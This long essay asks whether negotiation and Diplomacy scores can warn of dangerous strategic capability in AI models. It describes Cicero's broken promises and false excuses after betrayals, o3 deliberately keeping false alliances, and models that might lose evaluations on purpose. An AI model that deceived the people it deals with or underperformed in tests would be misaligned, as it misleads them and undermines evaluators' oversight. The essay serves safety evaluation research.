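# Negotiation skill as a warning sign of dangerous strategic capability in AI models

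## What a negotiation score would have to show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to bargain on behalf of people and firms. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Researchers also have models haggle over prices, play the board game Diplomacy and run simulated businesses, then rank them by how much they win. A negotiation score is any number used for such a ranking, such as a model's share of the gains from a deal, its win rate or its final bank balance.

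These rankings interest people who study catastrophic risk from AI. To get around the people in charge of it, a model would probably need to work out what they believe, deceive them on purpose, and gain resources or leverage that nobody meant it to have. Good negotiators seem to do milder versions of these things. If the resemblance is real, a rising negotiation score could serve as a proxy for dangerous strategic capability, and using it would take little extra work because the scores already exist. If the resemblance is superficial, relying on the score would raise false alarms about models that are merely good at haggling, and could miss dangerous models that are bad at it.

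### One price, several explanations

Suppose a seller will not accept less than $40 for a bicycle and a buyer will not pay more than $100. Each limit is a reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note, describes it as the point "beyond which a party will not go". The $60 between the two limits is the surplus. Any price between them leaves both people better off than no deal, and the price determines only how they divide the $60. At a price *p*, the seller's share is (*p* − 40)/60. The split is even at $70, while at $90 the seller gets $50 of the $60, or 83 percent.

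Suppose a model plays the seller of a bicycle and closes at $90. It may have known that similar bicycles sell for about $95, opened high and hardly moved, paying no attention to the buyer. It may have bluffed by inventing a rival buyer who had offered $88. Or the buyer may have been weak, and any seller would have got $90.

Patience could also explain the price. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties who know each other's limits take turns making offers, and the surplus loses value with each round of delay. The party who makes the first offer gets (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂) of the surplus, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the fractions of value that the first and second party keep after one round of delay. If both keep 95 percent, a seller who opens gets about 51 percent of the surplus and the price is about $71. If the seller still keeps 95 percent but the buyer keeps only 80 percent, the seller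 gets 83 percent and the price is $90, even though neither party has lied or guessed anything.

Experiments with real models support this. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with a buyer who had private information about demand and a seller who did not. The prompts stated how costly delay was to each side. Those stated patience levels accounted for 90 percent of the variation in surplus division that the design produced, though a narrower range of patience levels would have lowered that figure. Still, the operator can quickly change a model's patience in this set-up by editing a line in the prompt.

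Results also varied by the model's maker. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship, a highly capable model, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships. The weakest opponents, the least capable tier of models, accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the top tier. The choice of goods can also change a score. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 took 44 to 50 percent as a buyer whatever the item cost, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller fell from 55 to 45 percent as items became more expensive.

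### The three traits

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another party believes, wants and intends, and to use this to predict what it will do. A seller who correctly judges that a buyer will pay up to $100, rather than $75, can hold out for a higher price. On its page about the reservation point, the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to estimate the other side's alternative to a deal, its target and its reservation point, or limit.

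Psychologists and AI researchers have mostly tested theory of mind with questions about what a character in a story believes. *DialToM* (2026), following work by Riemer and colleagues, distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is choosing one's own actions accordingly. A model can be much better at the first than the second. On the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must coordinate with each other, Google's Gemini-Pro got 63.3 percent on questions about beliefs and 6.7 percent on the tasks that required acting on them. o3 got 52.5 and 5.0 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Models newer than o3 may well have narrowed it, and an agent can also fail a task for reasons unrelated to other minds, such as poor planning.

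The gap supports using negotiation as a test. A seller gains nothing from knowing the buyer's limit unless it uses that knowledge in its offers, so a bargaining game at least exercises the functional kind. The problem is that the seller with the price list also got $90.

Strategic deception means deliberately causing a false belief in another party to reach a goal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects the misleading output for that reason. A seller model that had mixed up two conversations, and so treated the rival buyer as real, would produce the same sentence as the bluffer and get the same $90 without meeting these conditions. Researchers have ways to tell the two apart that don't use the final price. They can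 change the incentive to deceive and see whether the behaviour changes, read the model's written reasoning, compare its stated intentions with what it then does, or probe its internal representations.

A bluff helps a negotiator if the other side believes it and gives way, but that happens less reliably than one might expect. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models haggle over groceries. In some trials one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own, plus a likely range for its counterpart's. A judge model rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for keeping quiet without lying. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, close to the level for statements that are misleading but technically true. They also got the worse of the deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, an informed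 seller kept 29 percent of the surplus and the uninformed buyer 70 percent. The agents conceded towards the ambitious opening offers of counterparts who did not know better, and their misleading remarks did not make up for it. (The judge was GPT-5.2, also one of the five contestants, so the honesty ratings deserve some caution.)

Existing tests of deception are also weakest at covering misleading truths. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabrication, while only three touch on statements that are true but framed to mislead.

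Power-seeking is acquiring resources, leverage or control over others beyond what the assigned task needs. Leverage helps in a negotiation: if the bicycle seller finds a second buyer who will pay $80, the lowest price the seller will accept rises from $40 to $80. But looking for a second buyer is part of selling a bicycle well, so it isn't power-seeking. A single sale offers almost nothing to acquire beyond what the task needs. A long game with territory, suppliers or rivals to dominate offers more, which is one reason to treat Diplomacy and simulated businesses separately from price haggling.

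Psychologists divide the human version of the trait further. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a need for power, a tendency to seek personal impact or control, from power as a value, which means treating status and control as desirable ends. They add that nobody has yet shown whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

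A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. A model may be able to lie very well but seldom do so, or it may lie constantly but badly.

Researchers have organised the testing of AI for severe risks around this distinction since 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed two kinds of test for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and an alignment evaluation checks whether it has the propensity to use its abilities that way.

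Shevlane and colleagues' list of nine dangerous capabilities does not include negotiation, but three entries are close to it. Deception covers constructing believable falsehoods and "making accurate predictions about the effect of a lie on a human", so it includes some theory of mind. Persuasion and manipulation covers shaping people's beliefs and getting them to do things they would not otherwise do. Political strategy covers the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain influence among many others. They put power-seeking among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for, rather than on this list.

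A negotiation score that warned of all three traits would therefore have to measure both capability and propensity, because theory of mind is a capability, power-seeking is a propensity, and strategic deception involves both. One could argue that measuring capability is enough. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are wrong. Under that cautious rule, a score that measured only skill at deceiving people would be useful even if the model was usually honest.

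Evaluators have since put the idea into practice, and AI companies have written safety frameworks that tie safeguards to test results. In 2024, for example, Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in five areas, which *ANCHOR* (2026) lists as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and weapons of mass destruction. This work has included conversation games from early on. In "Make-me-say", a Google DeepMind project that Shevlane and colleagues describe, the model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Unlike a sale price, the score in that game depends directly on steering someone who does not know the aim.

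Propensities also behave differently from capabilities in the mathematics of testing. Standard test theory gives the probability that a test taker succeeds at an item as

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace this for propensities with a product of two such curves,

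P = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency and *A* scales the peak to 1. The result is a hill. Success is likely inside the band from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ and falls away on both sides, because too little of a tendency can hurt as much as too much.

If bluffing works like that, nobody could tell from a negotiation score how much a model bluffs. A seller that never bluffs may accept too low a price, and a seller that lies in every message may drive the buyer off. Both would earn the same middling score, below that of a moderate bluffer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, but not deception. They found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. Romero and colleagues have since extended the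 method to 28 tendencies, including need for power and Machiavellianism, but so far they have checked only how well a second model recovers the intended labels of the test items. It produced an exact match in 30.5 percent of cases.

### An early proposal to test both at once

The idea of using negotiation for safety testing is several years old. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (2024), Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues proposed using bargaining games to measure performance and alignment together. The models they used are long obsolete, so the work is now of interest for its design.

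Two agents negotiated over one or two issues, such as the rent in a tenancy agreement. Each had a private table showing what every outcome was worth to it, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Before each public message, an agent wrote a private note, in which the researchers asked it which offers it would accept and which it thought the other side would accept. They counted a lapse in internal faithfulness if its next offer contradicted the first answer, and a lapse in external faithfulness if the offer gave away more than the agent thought the other side required. Theory of mind here meant estimating the other side's table.

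The two kinds of measurement ranked the models differently. Playing against itself, GPT-4 was the most faithful model, at 0.91 on the internal measure and 0.92 on the external one, yet it reached agreement in only 28 percent of games. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 was the strongest negotiator overall when models played each other. GPT-4's results rest on about 15 runs per setting because of the cost, so its exact rank is unreliable.

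"Alignment" in this study meant consistency and following instructions. An agent that badly misjudged its opponent would have scored well if it acted consistently on that misjudgment, and so would a consistent liar. The study's lasting contribution is the private note, which gave the researchers a record of what the agent had expected, separate from what it won.

### Four requirements for a proxy

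In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4 percent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. A negotiation score would have to meet four requirements to stand in for a dangerous trait.

A negotiation score must rise with the trait it is meant to detect. If a model becomes better at deceiving people but its share of the surplus stays the same, the score is useless as a warning. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report a possible example of this failure, in which the average profits of five models fell within 0.01 of each other while their honesty ratings ranged from 1.11 to about 1.36. That comparison is weaker than it looks because each model bargained against itself, so its average share had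 to be half the surplus, apart from lost deals. Only games between different models, or against a fixed opponent, can show whether the score rises with the trait.

The score must also stay low when a model lacks the trait. A patient or lucky seller can score high without it, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that such sellers are common. Testers can reduce this problem by giving every model the same prompt, goods and opponents.

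A negotiation score would have to measure something beyond general ability. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, and they bargain better partly because they keep track of offers and make fewer arithmetic mistakes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if every benchmark correlates highly with every other, there is little reason to say that any of them measures a specific attribute. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found this problem in some safety tests. Model rankings on one accuracy score for social bias matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. For example, a test item might say that Maria and John go to the gym together and then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't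 enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through either prejudice or bad reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two bargaining games may therefore rank models similarly because both are scored in money.

Finally, the score must predict behaviour elsewhere. The worry is how a deceptive model will treat its overseers or use control of something valuable, and how it bargains over bicycles matters only as evidence about that. Such prediction is possible in principle, since Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used tendencies estimated on one benchmark to predict behaviour on tasks they had held back. For bargaining, someone would have to show that, among models of similar general ability, high scorers misbehave more in a different setting.

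### How much a high score should change one's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the second requirement. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a dangerous level of strategic deception. Suppose further that 90 percent of those models get a high negotiation score, and that 60 percent of the harmless ones do too, because they are patient, well informed or simply capable. Out of 1,000 models:

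| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| All | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Of the 630 high scorers, 90 are dangerous, or about 14 percent. A high score therefore raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 14, even though the test catches nine in ten dangerous models. Catching all of them would raise the estimate to only about 16 percent. Reducing the share of harmless models that score high from 60 percent to 10 would raise it to 50 percent.

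A low score is more informative than a high one in this example, since only 10 of the 370 low scorers, or 2.7 percent, are dangerous. The test may therefore be better suited to ruling out danger than to detecting it, but only if the models tried to win. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model aware of its situation could deliberately show the desired behaviour during an evaluation. A model that lost its negotiations on purpose would score low however able it was.

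## Cicero, the first program to play Diplomacy well in conversation

In the board game Diplomacy, first sold in 1959, players bargain with each other for hours and can break any deal they make. This gives them more chances to betray each other than the buyer and seller of a bicycle, who are done once they agree on a price. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero became the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level while talking to people in ordinary English. Critics have since cited Cicero as proof that AI has learned to deceive, while members of its own team say it proves that playing honestly wins.

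### The rules, and why betrayal pays

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centres. A player can keep no more armies and fleets in total than the number of centres they hold, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright.

Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then submits orders simultaneously. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Two units of equal strength block each other, so a player attacking alone usually makes little progress. Much of the talk is therefore about who will support whom, but the rules don't require players to keep their promises. In the variant called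 no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, players may not talk.

A player who trusts an ally leaves their shared border lightly defended, which makes betrayal profitable for the ally. Most games end without an outright winner. In the league Cicero joined, each player's score in such a game was the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Suppose four players survive with 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres. Each leader scores 100/300, or 33 percent. If one leader takes two centres from the other on the last turn, their score rises to 144/308, or 47 percent.

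Betrayal is riskier earlier in the game, because the victim can spend the remaining turns on revenge. People lie in Diplomacy, but not often. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed twelve games in which human players had labelled their own messages, and found 842 lies among 17,289 messages, about 5 percent.

### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Earlier Diplomacy programs mostly followed hand-written rules and, according to *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, played far worse than humans. Neural networks later closed much of the gap, but only in the version of the game without conversation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) added conversation by combining a planning engine, which chose the moves, with a language model, which wrote messages about them.

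Both learned from games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy.net. The team had 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversation, with almost 13 million messages. One model learned to predict a player's next move from the board and from what the player had said and heard. Such imitation is brittle, because a model can pick up accidental links between words and moves. The planner therefore assumed that each player *i* also cares about winning, and looked for the strategy π*ᵢ* that maximises

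U*ᵢ* = u*ᵢ*(π) − λ · D(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*).

Here u*ᵢ* is the player's expected score, which the program learned to estimate by playing against itself. τ*ᵢ* is the imitation model's prediction, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the strategy departs from it. When λ is large, the planner predicts that people will do what they usually do after such a conversation, and when it is small, that they will do whatever gives them the highest expected score.

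Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, as France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England's fleet will retreat, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90 percent confidence and attacks first. If England demands that France also abandon two valuable positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place to defend.

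Cicero had a narrow, functional theory of mind, since it used what people said to predict their actions and then acted on those predictions. It also kept track of who knew what, so when it planned an attack with an ally, it predicted the victim's moves assuming the victim had not heard about the plan. But it considered only how conversation would affect the current turn's moves, and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

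To choose its own move, Cicero rated each option by its expected score plus 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a person would choose it after the same conversation. The weight of only 0.003 meant that expected score could easily outweigh a promise. Suppose Cicero has promised to support England, and the imitation model gives a 90 percent chance that a person would now do so and a 1 percent chance that they would attack instead. The probability term then favors support by 0.003 × ln(0.90/0.01), or about 0.0135. If a whole game is worth 1, Cicero will break its promise when it expects attacking to raise its score by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

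The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2022. Before the model wrote a message, the planner gave it a pair of moves, which the team called an intent. One was the move Cicero planned to make, and the other was the move that would be best for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly play. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message.

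Giving the language model the real plan was the main step towards honesty. The team also had to teach it to write messages that matched a plan, from training data full of human lies. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team looked for turns after which another player would be likely to write something like "you lied to me last turn". They removed the worst 5 percent of turns before training the model that labelled each message with the moves it was about.

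Finally, Cicero passed its draft messages through filters. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and another check screened for drafts that contradicted the plan, catching 65 percent of the 20 contradictions in a test set. A third filter dealt with strategy. Cicero estimated how the recipient would react to each of eight drafts and how well its own planned move would then turn out. If the drafts differed enough, it threw out the worst three. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce a plan to play rock. The filter selected messages for their effect on what another player would believe and do, though it did not make Cicero say anything false.

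### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who had not been told it was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. An even split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3 percent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

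No opponent's in-game messages suggested that they had noticed Cicero was a program. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped it pass as human, because people in a hurry make similar mistakes. They describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Two people on the project went further and said that honesty improved Cicero's play. Andrew Goff, a champion player who worked with the team, told Vice that "Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie" (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*). *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Adam Lerer as saying that the team abandoned deception because Cicero was bad at judging the long-term consequences of a lie. Neither source gives figures. If they are right, Cicero scored higher when it lied less, so anyone who treated a higher score as a sign of more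 deception would have had the relationship backwards.

### The charge of deception

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". In their most serious example, which they call premeditated deception, Cicero was playing France. It agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

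They also describe Cicero breaking agreements. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. In another case, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

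When Cicero came out, Mike Lewis, one of its developers at Meta, explained its broken promises by writing that all its messages matched what it currently planned to do, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". In December 2022, when the team answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, Goff likewise said that Cicero lied only by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them and the plan changed later. Park and colleagues reject this explanation for the North Sea, since Cicero made its promise to England after it had arranged the attack with Germany. *AI systems are already deceiving us* (Ahmed, 2024) reports that Meta did not dispute the examples when Agence France-Presse asked about them. Meta replied that Cicero was "purely a research project" trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in products.

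The two sides partly disagree about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues' definition covers any regular pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, regardless of what happens inside the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led people to accept. It adds that a review before the project began would not have flagged the work, because nobody was trying to build a deceptive system. The stricter definition of strategic deception requires the system to choose a message because it misleads. A promise of support followed by an attack can happen in at least three ways, only one of which meets this stricter definition.

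| | Plan when the promise goes out | Final order | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned lie | Attack | Attack | The program selects the promise because it misleads |
| Slip | Attack | Attack | The language model fails to follow the plan |
| Dropped promise | Support | Attack | The planner finds a better move afterwards |

England suffers the same attack whether Cicero planned the lie or dropped a promise, but the difference matters for predicting what the system would do elsewhere. A planned lie requires a model of the victim's beliefs and a reason to exploit them, while a dropped promise requires only a planner that gives little weight to its earlier words. Cicero was such a planner, so one would expect it to drop promises. It also generated some messages that contradicted its plan by mistake. When experts from the team rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations, they found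 that 93 percent were consistent with the plan.

The North Sea case is harder to classify. *We need to talk about Cicero*, another LessWrong essay, concedes that Cicero technically could have changed its plan between messages, but calls that reading absurd and argues that the effect on the other player matters more. The reading is less absurd given that Cicero replanned after every message. A slip is also plausible. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the language model had trouble with hostile plans because people seldom announce an attack honestly. A model trained on human conversation may well have learned to write something reassuring before an attack, and the strategic filter would have tended to discard a draft that gave the attack away.

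Park and colleagues used the order of the messages to infer what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Their evidence shows that Cicero misled people and benefited from it, but does not establish that it chose the promise because it was false. Settling that would require looking up the plan Cicero held at the time.

The girlfriend story is the weakest example. Cicero's plans consisted of moves on the board, so a remark about a phone call could neither match nor contradict them. Brown and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players chat about theirs, and that they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The remark was false and may have made Cicero seem more human, but it looks like an imitation of how human players chat.

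### Where the wins came from

Cicero's league score could not show how much its conversation had helped. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of conversation from that of tactics. They first had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself, with only three of the seven copies able to send messages in each game. Those three used full English in 60 games, sent only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the remaining 60.

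Talking made almost no difference in this experiment. Messages about moves, the most useful kind, gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia made a much larger difference, 2.8 centres. However, seven copies of one program already play alike and may have little useful information to exchange. The experiment also does not show how a silent Cicero would do against humans who talk to each other and might ally against it.

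Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats, for more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. Supply centres are better evidence, because Cicero averaged more of them than the human players did with all seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

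To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before the talking started, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They used software to translate messages into moves. They counted a success when a player made a move that another player had suggested and that was not in their original plan. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages. People succeeded with other people 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero with people.

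Some of that gap may come from prejudice against machines, since people may turn down a good suggestion because a program made it. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew that at least one opponent was a program. They got better at spotting it during the game, and by the end their guesses reached an F-score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no errors. Meta's team had kept Cicero's identity secret partly because players in earlier experiments had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

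One of the study's measures of deception was the broken commitment, a message promising a move that the sender did not then make. People broke commitments to each other in 1.5 percent of messages and to Cicero in 1.2 percent, while Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76 percent. These rates are based on 35, 63 and 53 flagged messages, respectively, and in an accuracy check only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. The measure also counts a change of plan as deception, and it misses false promises of a general alliance, which name no particular move.

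The human players also marked each message they received as true or false. They suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages and 7.1 percent of those from other people, even though people broke their commitments more often than Cicero did. These suspicions were unreliable. Of the 162 messages from other people that players marked as lies, only five were lies according to the sender.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and is both less persuasive and less deceptive than people. Their evidence that it wins through strategy is strong. The deception result is better evidence of Cicero's propensity to deceive than of its capability, because Meta had designed the program to state its real plans and the study didn't test how well it could lie if asked to.

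### Silence, excuses and betrayal without words

Counting false promises also misses some of the behaviour that an expert player found most effective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero and played against Meta's programs. He says that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves. It often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray, because its draft messages were honest about the attack and the strategic filter rejected every one.

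On the next turn Cicero quite often apologised, saying it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it had copied this from people, who say such things after a silence. The excuse was false, but it worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player. Players forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating. The broken-commitment measure would not count any of this, because Cicero had made no promise.

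Zijlstra also describes Diplodocus, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy without messages between players. In one game it played Italy and moved into the home territory of Zijlstra's Austria, which is normally an act of war. It then built fleets, which he took as a friendly sign, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his when this had no tactical use. He began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. He may be reading a plan into moves that the program chose one turn at a time. Still, its moves alone led him to trust it, and doing so hurt his position.

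Zijlstra is a single witness with a stake in Cicero's reputation, and he gives no counts. That stake makes his account of the excuses more credible, because the account does not make Cicero look good.

### What a win rate can say about social skill

A high win rate in full-press Diplomacy, the version with conversation, shows some social competence, because a player whom all its neighbours distrust will struggle however good its tactics are. Over 40 games, Cicero kept enough human allies to score twice as much as its opponents. It also predicted what people would do well enough to choose moves that worked against them.

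The number also mixes too many things together. To isolate social skill, a tester could have the same program play the same people with and without conversation, then subtract one score from the other. The difference would measure how much conversation helped, but honest coordination raises it as readily as lying does. It would also exclude the kind of skill that Diplodocus showed, since a program can win trust and exploit it through moves alone. To learn about deception, a tester needs to know what the program planned when it sent each message, as well as its final order. Cicero's design makes it possible to record those plans, but general-purpose language models playing without special training have no separate planner to inspect.

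A win rate is even weaker evidence of power-seeking. The assigned task in Diplomacy is to conquer Europe, so a program that captures every centre it can reach is only pursuing the goal it was given.

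## General-purpose models playing Diplomacy

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. By 2025, ordinary chatbots could play the full game, including the conversation, without any training for it. If such a model deceives well, it must have learned to do so from its general training.

### The exhibition of 2025

In June 2025, the media company Every began streaming Diplomacy games between chatbots on Twitch. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, which played seven at a time. Before each set of orders, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone.

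Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes OpenAI's o3 keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. In one game, o3, playing Italy, assured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, that they were allies while it arranged Germany's downfall. Anthropic's Claude models stayed peaceful even when that meant certain defeat. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), which calls o3 "ChatGPT 3.0", reports that it was the overwhelming winner across 15 runs. In one run, o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its alliance with Gemini for the sake of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

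The evidence that o3 deceived on purpose is stronger than the evidence that Cicero did, because the chatbots kept private diaries. In its diary, o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". A diary entry is only more text from the same model, and o3 may have written this one after the fact, but it describes both the false belief and how o3 meant to use it.

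Highlights from dozens of games, with different models in different seats, cannot show that winners lied more than losers did, so they leave open whether deceit won the games. Claude's reputation as a pacifist bound to lose also needed correcting within months. In August 2025, Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reported results from 20-game series against weaker opponents, in which Claude Sonnet 4 did best among models playing without specially written prompts. Perhaps a peaceful model loses to o3 but does well against weak players.

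### Turning the board into text

Alex Duffy built the exhibition for Every, and the software behind it became a research tool. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), which the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published in 2026, describes a system that lets any language model play the full game.

A language model cannot look at a map, so the software describes the position in words. For an Italian army in Venice, for instance, it lists the neighbouring territories and their owners, the nearest foreign unit (an Austrian fleet in Trieste) and the nearest supply centres that Italy does not hold. It also lists every legal move. Even with this help, the game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid.

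Each turn, all seven models send messages simultaneously for several rounds. Before submitting its orders, each model writes a private summary of what it has agreed to, rates every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and states which of its agreed moves it intends to make. A model that fails to answer or writes nonsense gets another try. If that fails too, its units hold their positions.

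The researchers reduced each game to one number:

Score = *Y*ₐₗᵢᵥₑ + *SC* + *W* · (*Y*ₘₐₓ − *Y*_win)

*Y*ₐₗᵢᵥₑ is the year the model was eliminated, or the final year if it survived. *SC* is its number of supply centres at that point. *W* is 1 if the model won and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards an early win. Games could run to 1925, and the published scores imply that years are counted from 1900. A model that survives to the end therefore gets 25 points for survival alone, and with 10 centres it scores 25 + 10 = 35. One that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

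In the benchmark, the tested model played France in all 20 games, with three rounds of messages per turn. Its six opponents were all copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. This design removes much of the luck of drawing a different country or different rivals, but it also means the score measures success against one weak opponent, which may have peculiar weaknesses.

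### How much of the score is general ability

o3 came first with 41.2 points, ahead of Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6. The lowest of the 12 models in the published table, Google's small Gemma 3, scored 29.4. By the formula, Gemma typically survived with four or five centres, having started with three.

Duffy and colleagues compared these scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation was 0.65, which they present as reassurance that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. It is also a concern for anyone hoping to detect a specific dangerous skill, because ratings based on everyday questions already account for about 42 percent of the variation in Diplomacy scores (0.65 squared).

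The other 58 percent could be strategic skill that Chatbot Arena doesn't measure, but it could also be noise or something trivial. Llama 3.3, which had the lowest Arena rating of the 12, scored 38.1 in Diplomacy, while the much higher-rated Qwen3-235B scored 35.4, and the scores don't explain why. With only 12 models, the correlation is also imprecise, and a standard calculation puts its true value between about 0.1 and 0.9.

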